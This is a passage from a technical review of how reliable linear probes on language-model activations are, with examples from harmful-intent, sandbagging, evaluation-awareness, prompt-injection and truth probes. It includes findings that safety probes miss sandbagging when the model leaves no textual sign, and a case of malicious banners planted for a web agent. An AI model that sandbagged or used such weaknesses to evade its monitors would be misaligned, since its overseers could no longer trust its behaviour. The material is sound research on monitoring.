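Probes trained on datasets of harmful requests are especially prone to shortcuts, because the harmful prompts mention weapons and hacking while the harmless ones ask for recipes or travel advice. *False Sense of Security* found that probes for malicious prompts had learned trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes how, in biology, probes consequently raise false alarms on experts' harmless questions, which contain the same technical terms as harmful requests.

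*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at ICML 2026, tested what high probe scores were due to by removing the words that best predicted the label. Across several language models, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

This is a strange number, because guessing would give 0.5. At 0.10, a random malicious prompt gets a lower score than a random harmless one nine times out of ten, so the probe still separates the two classes but ranks them in the wrong order. If the scores in each class follow bell curves with the same spread, then

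AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.10 means that d is −1.8.

The noise cancelling described in the section on weights can produce such a reversal. In an invented example, malicious prompts have on average 5 units more trigger-word signal and 1.8 units more technical detail than harmless ones. Within each class, each quantity has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear probe then has weights in the ratio 4.1 to −0.7. The weight on technical detail is negative, although malicious prompts have more of it, because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the trigger-word signal. This probe has an AUROC above 0.999.

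Suppose someone removes the trigger words, so their signal is the same in every prompt. Only the negative weight still affects the ranking. The malicious prompts have more technical detail, so they get lower scores, and the AUROC falls to 0.10.

The editing can also reverse the ranking by leaving traces. If blanks replace the trigger words, the malicious prompts will contain more blanks than the harmless ones, and the ranking will reverse if blanks lower the probe's score.

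In both cases, flipping the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90. The result is therefore good evidence that the probe depended on those words, but it isn't evidence that the activations lack other information about intent. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would test whether they do. Removing words can also change the correct label. For example, "How do I build a bomb?" is no longer clearly malicious without its last word.

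Disguising the words isn't enough to rule out keyword detection, either. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that probes still worked, with an AUROC of up to 0.989, on models fine-tuned to use a character cipher. That rules out a dependence on the exact spelling. But a model that has learned to read the cipher may represent an enciphered keyword much as it represents the ordinary one, so the probe could still detect it.

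### Probes that read about the behaviour

Sometimes the text states what the probe is supposed to detect. A system prompt may tell the model to do badly on a test, or the model may write in its reasoning that it intends to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, also from ICML 2026, examined this for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the revealing text lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

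The study also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a behaviour so that researchers can study it. These models showed the behaviour without putting it into words. For sandbagging, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 on the model organisms and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. For bias, it was 0.58 on the model organisms and 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation.

The sandbagging probe did no better than guessing when the text showed no sign of sandbagging, which is when a safety monitor matters most. However, the comparison changes the model as well as the text, because each model organism is a different model. Training a model to sandbag silently might change how it represents sandbagging. The model might also simply learn to give worse answers, which would leave no sandbagging to represent. The filtered results don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

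### Baselines made from text

The simplest check on a probe for text is to train a classifier on word counts, using the same training and test examples. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's high score is no evidence that it detects anything subtler than vocabulary. The baseline should be weak, because a powerful text classifier could match the probe by using the text's meaning, and that match would not show whether the probe uses a shortcut.

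In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran this check on probes for harmful requests in four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The training set, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?", and 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt missing from its training data and chose the layer without using the test prompts.

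He then tested the same probes on prompts from OR-Bench, which other people had written. It has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, and 655 toxic ones.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

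The text classifier in the table used short sequences of characters. On XSTest, a classifier using single words did worse (0.679), and one using prompt length was useless (0.508).

These results are more favourable to probes than those of the two ICML studies. On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier in every group of prompts, so the probes were not just counting words. But the advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench, and for Llama it was only 0.03. The comparison may also make the probes look slightly better than they are. A text classifier trained on 450 prompts has no information about words outside them, while a language model has learned which words have similar meanings. A probe could therefore beat the text classifier by recognising alarming words that were not in its training prompts, and still be a kind of keyword detector.

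The false alarms suggest that this happens. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Thresholds also didn't carry over between datasets, since one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Matching everything but the property

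Matched examples such as those in XSTest are a more direct test than word counts, but it is difficult to decide what to match. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. Test questions usually come in a fixed format, unlike most real requests. The study used a two-by-two design that partly separated a prompt's purpose from its format, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the format.

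*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), for example, studies an agent that performs tasks on web pages and is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. In the attack, a banner on the page contained a malicious instruction. A linear probe distinguished steps with the banner from steps without it with an AUROC of 0.998.

They then put other banners on the same screenshots, in the same place, font and colour. One had a harmless instruction, another had gibberish of the same length, and a third was a plain coloured rectangle. The probe separated gibberish banners from clean pages about as well as it had separated malicious ones. When they compared malicious banners directly with gibberish, the confidence interval for the AUROC included 0.5. The probe had mostly learned to detect banners with writing on them.

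The test set had only 20 examples of each kind, so a moderate difference between malicious text and gibberish remains possible. Li and colleagues also didn't train a new probe for this comparison, and one trained to tell the two banners apart might succeed. As with the deleted trigger words, the result concerns what this probe learned from its training set.

Their check on attacks hidden in text is less convincing. A classifier that used only four numbers, such as the step number and the length of the prompt, had an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes had 0.705 and 0.771. But one of the four numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The probes never see the clean version, so they can't have used this difference. The perfect score shows that the four numbers are enough to classify this dataset, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on them.

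### Asking the model

A text-only baseline tests whether a probe uses information beyond the words in the input. Another useful baseline is to ask the language model a question about the input, such as "Is this request harmful?", and use the probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as a score. The AUROC of this score can be compared with the probe's. Using only the final yes or no would discard the model's degree of confidence. Including some labelled examples in the prompt makes the comparison fairer, since the probe had a training set.

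If the model answers as accurately as the probe, there is no need to assume that the activations hold knowledge the model doesn't express. The evidence on whether probes are more accurate is mixed. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates of economic statistics than the language model's text output, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

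*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used a mean-difference direction from 50 questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer's text. A common misconception can be very probable as text even if the model would call it false when asked, so this baseline isn't equivalent to asking the model. In two of the models, the directions from different question sets were almost perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. Another possibility is that each direction partly reflects how the correct answers in that set are written, which a text-only baseline could test.

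A probe's gain over a baseline is smaller when the baseline is stronger. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with features of the prompt, including the question's category, as predictors of whether small models answer correctly. Hidden states raised accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points over the best of these baselines, less than the variation between test folds. Some categories are harder than others, so a probe that recognises the category can predict many of the mistakes.

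Adding the probe's score to the baseline is often more informative than comparing the two. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this with a baseline built from the model's outputs. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though probes alone scored higher on this task than on multiple choice. Knowing which identifier was involved was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, so there was very little left to add.

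### A score of 0.99 under five checks

Suppose a probe for harmful requests has an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out prompts, but the harmful prompts come from one website and the harmless ones from another. The probe's developer compares it with a classifier based on word counts, the same kind of probe on an untrained model, and the model's own answer. She then repeats the comparison on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words, and on prompts from a new source.

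| Test prompts | Probe | Word counts | Probe on untrained model | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Matched pairs | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| New source | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

By the bell-curve formula, the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes falls from 3.3 standard deviations to 1.4 on the matched pairs and 1.0 on the new source. The first row gives almost no evidence about the model, because counting words does nearly as well. The untrained model does about as well as word counts in every row, as expected if its hidden states mostly preserve which words are in the prompt.

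The matched pairs provide the best evidence for the probe. The probe scores 0.84 on them, where vocabulary is little help, so the trained model's activations contain some information about harmfulness beyond the alarming words. On the new source, however, the model's own answer scores higher than the probe. If combining the two gives 0.81, the probe adds only 0.01 to the score of the model's answer alone.

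The developer might still prefer the probe as a filter, since it needs no extra question and takes very little compute. She would have to choose its threshold again for the new source, and it would probably perform more like the last row than the first.

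## Testing use by removing what the probe reads

A probe can pass every check so far and still detect a property that the language model never uses. A necessity test checks for this by erasing the property from the activations, running the rest of the model on the result, and measuring how its behaviour changes. If its answers get worse, the model apparently needed the property; otherwise, it can apparently do without it.

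The erasure must remove sentiment and little else for a drop in accuracy to be evidence that the model uses sentiment, and it must leave no sentiment behind for unchanged accuracy to be evidence that the model does not.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

Networks can carry information that is useless for the task they were trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. They trained the encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some encoders only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the task. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects.

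They then probed the encoders on new sentences in which the property did vary. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, where guessing gives 50%:

| Property | Probe accuracy, trained on ordinary pairs | Probe accuracy, trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

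Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, the accuracy for tense was only about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training. This isn't very surprising, because "walks" and "walked" start with different vectors, and there is no reason for training on only past-tense verbs to make those vectors more alike.

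In a simpler experiment, the task was to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information and did the task just as well. All these networks are older and far smaller than current language models, which have much more capacity for information that their task doesn't require.

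### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed the necessity test into a full procedure. They wanted to know which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts a word. To erase a property, they used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Delete the classifier's directions, one per class, from every hidden state.
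3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.

For a property with two values, each round is the ablation from the opening section, applied to the newest classifier's direction.

The procedure has two controls. Deleting any large set of directions can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In the second control, they gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that one property is enough to explain the damage.

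BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any erasure, since in this version of the experiment it could see the word it had to predict. The last three columns show its accuracy afterwards:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Property erased | Random directions deleted | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
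| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but a property can be probed accurately even when erasing it does no harm. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, and erasing that information did no damage.

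The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage.

BERT predicted hidden words with 57% accuracy before anything was erased. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Most of the loss was on function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT seems to use this information slightly when the word is hidden.

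### Refitting the probe

Many researchers use a shorter test that deletes only the probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion may leave the property fully readable. The main experiments use small four-layer models trained on artificial tasks. In the parity task, the model tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, and in the bracket task, it tracks how many brackets are open.

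Jiang deleted the probe's direction, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In Mamba, a kind of model that uses a running state instead of attention, accuracy for parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

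A hidden state with two coordinates is enough to show what this does to the test. Suppose a property y is either 1 or −1, and the hidden state holds it twice:

h = (y, y)

If the probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting its direction gives

h_new = (0, y)

Consider a hidden state in which two coordinates each encode y, and a probe that reads only the first. After the first coordinate is removed, the probe gives every input the same score, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it was using the first coordinate, even though y is still available, and doesn't change if it was using the second, even though it may need y. The size of the drop therefore shows how much the model depends on the removed direction, not whether it needs y.

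The example is a little artificial, because an L2-penalised probe would weight two identical copies equally, and deleting its direction would then remove both. But the copies may have different scales, in which case deletion can fail. Suppose h = (y, 10y) and the probe is fitted after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Jiang's probes are. The probe gives the rescaled coordinates equal weights, which become 0.5 and 0.05 in the original coordinates. Deleting that direction leaves (−0.98y, 9.80y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly.

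*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. For a property with two values, deleting one direction makes the means equal only if that direction is parallel to the difference between them. In the last example, the mean difference points along (1, 10) and the probe along (10, 1), so deleting the probe's direction leaves the means different. Probes often tilt away from the mean difference to cancel noise, so a probe refitted after the deletion should recover at least some accuracy.

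### Erasing until no linear probe works

Jiang therefore went back to iterative projection, deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. The comparison was again with random subspaces of the same size. The damage is measured as

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so a value of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. These are averages over four fine-tuning runs of two pretrained models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates:

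| Model and task | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Chance | Relative drop, property erased | Relative drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, open brackets | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, open brackets | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, deleting one direction produced a relative drop of at most 0.036 in Pythia and almost none in Mamba, where the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting more directions suggests that the models do use the parity information, contrary to what the single-direction test indicated. The result for brackets is less clear because the procedure deleted 256 directions, a third of the layer's dimensions, and deleting that many random directions also does a lot of damage.

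Parity is a good test case because the right answer is known. These models were fine-tuned to output parity, so they must represent it in some form near the end of the computation. The subspace test detected this and the one-direction test missed it. This result is strong evidence against the one-direction test, but weaker evidence that the subspace test gives the right answer for a property the model doesn't output.

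The erasures were also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop from a complete erasure, which is reasonable if the deleted directions hold only the property. If they also hold other information the model uses, the drops could be too large. Random subspaces only partly control for this, since they match the deleted directions in number but not in variance. When Jiang deleted single random directions that were matched for variance, the relative drop was at most 0.004.

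Jiang also compared the layer where the number of open brackets was most readable with the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative drop there | Most damaging layer | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 |

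In all three models, the layer where deletion does the most damage comes before the layer where the probe is most accurate. In Mamba, the damage almost disappears over the last four layers, just as the probe becomes most accurate. Because these drops come from deleting a single direction, they measure how easily the deletion disrupts the model, not whether the model needs that direction. They also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2 at the most damaging layers. On parity, damage and probe accuracy peaked at the same layer in Pythia-160M, though the drop there was small. The comparison is still a good reason not to choose a layer for intervention by probe accuracy alone.

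### What else the erasure removes

Repeated projection erases a property more completely, but it can also erase other information. In the earlier example of noise cancelling, where h = (s + d, d) for sentiment s and length d, the probe's weights are 1 and −1. Deleting that direction turns both coordinates into s/2 + d, from which a new probe can still read some sentiment. The second round deletes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). This removes length too, so if the model used length, its accuracy would fall even if it had never used sentiment.

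The method introduced in *LEACE* avoids this. It finds the linear edit (plus a constant) that makes all the class averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. For two classes with mean difference δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and μ their average, its formula reduces to

h_new = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how much of the property the hidden state has, using the weights of a least-squares probe. The edit then subtracts that amount along the mean difference, not along the probe's direction. In the example, it subtracts s from the first coordinate and leaves (d, d), so a linear probe can no longer detect sentiment, but length is intact.

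Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before erasure.

| Property erased | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
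| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Iterative projection failed its control for two of the three properties, because deleting random directions did more damage. It removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine parts of speech, while LEACE removed 41 and 45. LEACE lowered probe accuracy to within about three points of what always guessing the most common class would achieve, or below it, and did more damage than random deletion for all three properties. BERT therefore does seem to use grammatical relations, but a loss of 7 points suggests a very different degree of dependence from a loss of 85.

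A third method, mean projection, deletes the directions between class averages. Its losses were larger than LEACE's, at 15 points for grammatical relations and 29 for fine parts of speech, as expected if some of those directions also hold other information. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection would leave (0, d), losing one of the two copies of length.

Correlated properties are a harder problem. Suppose a model predicts only whether a review is positive, and most horror films in the data have bad reviews. A probe for horror will probably also pick up some sentiment. Deleting what the probe reads then makes the model worse at predicting sentiment, and someone might conclude that the model was using genre.

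Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for genre can also use sentiment, even when the hidden states keep the two properties in separate coordinates and the genre coordinates alone are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If sentiment separates the horror films from the others among those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the classifier uses it.

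Kumar and colleagues tested iterative projection on classifiers trained so that they never used the concept to be erased. Erasing it should have had no effect, but accuracy on a synthetic task fell from 100% to 50%, the level of random guessing. A classifier that detects contradictions also ended up guessing when they erased the presence of words such as "never", unless those words and the label were uncorrelated in the data used for the erasure. Researchers relying on the drop in accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used these concepts.

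Comparing with random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because erasing them is unlikely to remove as much sentiment as erasing the directions read by a probe that has learned to detect it. LEACE doesn't solve the problem either. If horror reviews are mostly negative, the average hidden states of the two genres differ partly in sentiment, and LEACE has to remove that difference too, because a linear probe could otherwise use it to guess the genre. A better remedy is to fit the erasure on data in which genre and sentiment are independent.

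### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure using validation probes trained on separate data where the properties were independent of each other. Their two measures are completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes others.

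After a perfect erasure, a validation probe should give each of the property's k values the same probability. They define

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · distance from equal probabilities

where distance means total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, a probe that is still 90% sure of one of them is 0.4 away from equal probabilities, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probabilities for another property, divided by the largest change possible. They combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but gets a low score for reliability.

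The test used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). At the final layer, iterative projection had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. Another linear erasure method had a reliability of 0.43. Every intervention that switched the subject's number instead of erasing it scored higher.

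These completeness scores are hard to interpret because the validation probes stay fixed while the hidden states change. In the example h = (y, y), a validation probe that used only the first coordinate would give equal probabilities after the deletion. Completeness would be 1, although a refitted probe could still read y perfectly. The score can also be too low. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 90% for every altered state, completeness is 0.2, even though the probe's output no longer depends on the subject.

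Canby and colleagues raise the related concern that the validation probes were never trained on hidden states like the ones erasure should produce, because English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural. They take this as a problem with erasure itself, but it could also be a problem with using fixed probes to judge erasure. A refitted probe is a better test of whether the property is still linearly readable, while validation probes remain useful for finding damage to other properties.

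### Which bracket information a transformer uses

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied two-layer transformers trained on balanced brackets of at least 20 types. To predict which bracket can close next, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. In "([{}", for example, the top of the stack is "[", so the next closing bracket must be "]".

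They looked for three things in the activations: the top of the stack, the depth (how many brackets are open), and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, and at a closing bracket, the second layer's attention put about 98% of its weight on the matching opener. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values in the main model. The distance probe did much worse, with a correlation of 0.35 and a higher squared error than always predicting the average.

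Deleting the probe's directions for depth did not reduce accuracy in the four models trained on harder versions of the task. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace for distance also had no effect. But when Sharma and colleagues stopped each closing bracket from attending to its matching opener, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random attention link lowered it by only 1.4 points. They conclude that depth, distance and the top of the stack can all be decoded, but that the models causally use only the top of the stack.

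The experiments give stronger evidence that the model uses the top of the stack than that it can do without depth or distance. Blocking attention tests one route through the model, and the result is informative even if the top of the stack can still be decoded elsewhere. The argument about depth and distance depends on performance not dropping after they are erased, so the erasure has to be complete. Sharma and colleagues don't report refitting their probes after the deletions, so both properties may have remained readable. By Jiang's standard, their results don't show that the model can do without either.

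Two of their other results also suggest that deleting a probe's direction can understate how much the model uses the information. Deleting the probe's direction for the top of the stack had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention link. If they had tested all three properties only by deleting directions, the top of the stack would have looked much less important too. They also removed eight probe-aligned dimensions from the query and key vectors, which the model uses to compute attention, and this lowered the attention to the matching opener by 0.78. They therefore think the attention mechanism probably uses this information, although deleting it from the residual stream had little effect.

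In the controls for distance, deleting two random dimensions lowered accuracy by 20 points on average and deleting eight lowered it by 49. Deleting eight of the probe's dimensions lowered it by only 1.5 points. The probe had apparently found a part of the hidden state that matters unusually little to the output, but the model could still represent distance in other dimensions.

### What a linear erasure leaves behind

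Hidden states may still encode a property even when a refitted linear probe performs at chance. Suppose that in one coordinate, every negative review has the value 0, while half of the positive reviews have 2 and the other half have −2. Both classes average 0, so no linear classifier can separate them. But the absolute value of the coordinate identifies the class perfectly, and a feed-forward block can compute an absolute value with two neurons.

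Later layers can also make an erased property linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have recovered the property from a non-linear encoding or from BERT's special tokens, which the erasure skipped. *LEACE* proposes erasing the property at every layer in turn. This removes whatever becomes linearly readable again, but each layer can still use a non-linear encoding before the next erasure.

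Non-linear erasure has not solved the problem. Jiang cites earlier work in which an erasure that stopped one kind of non-linear classifier from recovering the property did not stop another. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that more powerful interventions can damage other properties more. At BERT's final layer, the non-linear interventions that Canby and colleagues tested had a selectivity of only 0.37 to 0.40, about half that of linear erasure. The comparison isn't exact, because those interventions switched the property to another value instead of erasing it.

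Linear erasure can leave behind information that the model still uses. In one of Jiang's small Mamba models, deleting 23 directions at the last layer reduced a new parity probe to 51.4% accuracy, barely above guessing, but the model still solved the parity task as well as before. The altered hidden states must still have contained parity in a form that the linear probes missed, because the model computes its answer from those states and the answer is the parity. The usual interpretation, that the model doesn't need parity at that layer, would therefore be wrong here.

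## Testing use by changing what the probe reads

If a model uses sentiment to judge reviews, erasing sentiment from its hidden states should make it less accurate, but so would many other kinds of damage. A more specific test sets the property to a new value and checks whether the output changes to match. If setting sentiment to negative in the hidden states of positive reviews reliably makes the model answer "negative", general damage is an unlikely explanation. The test can succeed even if the change misses some copies of the property. But if the output doesn't change to match, the model may be using a copy that the change missed, so a failed test is as hard to interpret as a failed erasure.

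### Steering and interchange

The simplest such test, often called steering, adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state:

h_new = h + αv

The researcher chooses the strength α. Interchange, introduced in the opening section, instead adds (v·h_source − v·h_base)v to the base input's hidden state, giving it the source's value along v.

In an invented example with two coordinates, a positive review has the hidden state (2, 0.5) and a negative one has (−2, −0.5). Both coordinates track sentiment, but the later layers use only the first, and the output is "positive" when it is above zero. The table shows what happens to the positive review when the negative one is the source.

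| Intervention | New hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.5) | Positive |
| Interchange along (1, 0) | (−2, 0.5) | Negative |
| Interchange along (0, 1) | (2, −0.5) | Positive |
| Interchange along (0.6, 0.8) | (0.08, −2.06) | Positive, barely |
| Adding −5 times (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, −3.5) | Negative |

A probe that reads only the second coordinate labels both reviews correctly, but interchange along its direction has no effect. For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), v·h is 1.6 in the positive review and −1.6 in the negative one, so interchange adds −3.2v to the positive review's hidden state. This moves the first coordinate almost to zero and the second to −2.06, about four times as far from zero as in either review.

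Steering harder along the same direction changes the answer. In this example, a large enough step along any direction that isn't perpendicular to the one the model uses would also change it, so changing the answer with a large step is weak evidence that the model uses that particular direction. Interchange avoids arbitrary strengths because it sets the value along v to one that a real input produced. But it can still create a combination of coordinates that no real input would produce.

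### Comparing truth directions

Marks and Tegmark made an early comparison of probe directions by their effect on the output. To find which hidden states affected the model's answer, they first gave LLaMA-2-13B a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching one from the true version about Toronto. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced hidden states at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the model had already formed its answer. They chose the end of the statement for steering.

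They then steered with each truth direction, adding it for false statements, as the section on weights described, and subtracting it for true ones. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

For example, if D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises D for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 0.75. The test statements were about Spanish words, a topic missing from the data used to fit the directions.

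| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

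In the smaller model, the mean difference does much better than logistic regression, both at making the model treat false statements as true and at making it treat true statements as false. In the larger model, logistic regression does slightly better at the latter. Adding negated statements to the probes' training data helps, probably because it separates truth from how probable the text is. True statements about cities tend to be probable text, but true negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan", tend to be improbable.

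The last row controls for that confusion. In the false-to-true columns, the direction for probable text does almost as well as some of the truth directions, or better. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, its effect on true statements is only 0.27, compared with at least 0.89 for the truth directions. This is the best evidence in the table that the truth directions change something other than probability.

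Later work refined these results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* still found an advantage for mean differences on truthfulness after controlling for how much each direction disturbed the model. Bürger and colleagues (2024) fitted truth and negation as separate terms so that a truth direction would also work on negated statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way a model could develop a truth direction. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, so recognising truth helped predict later text. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly.

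### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a truth direction are responsible for its effect. They used Bürger and colleagues' method to fit a probe to the layer 20 hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The prompts told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

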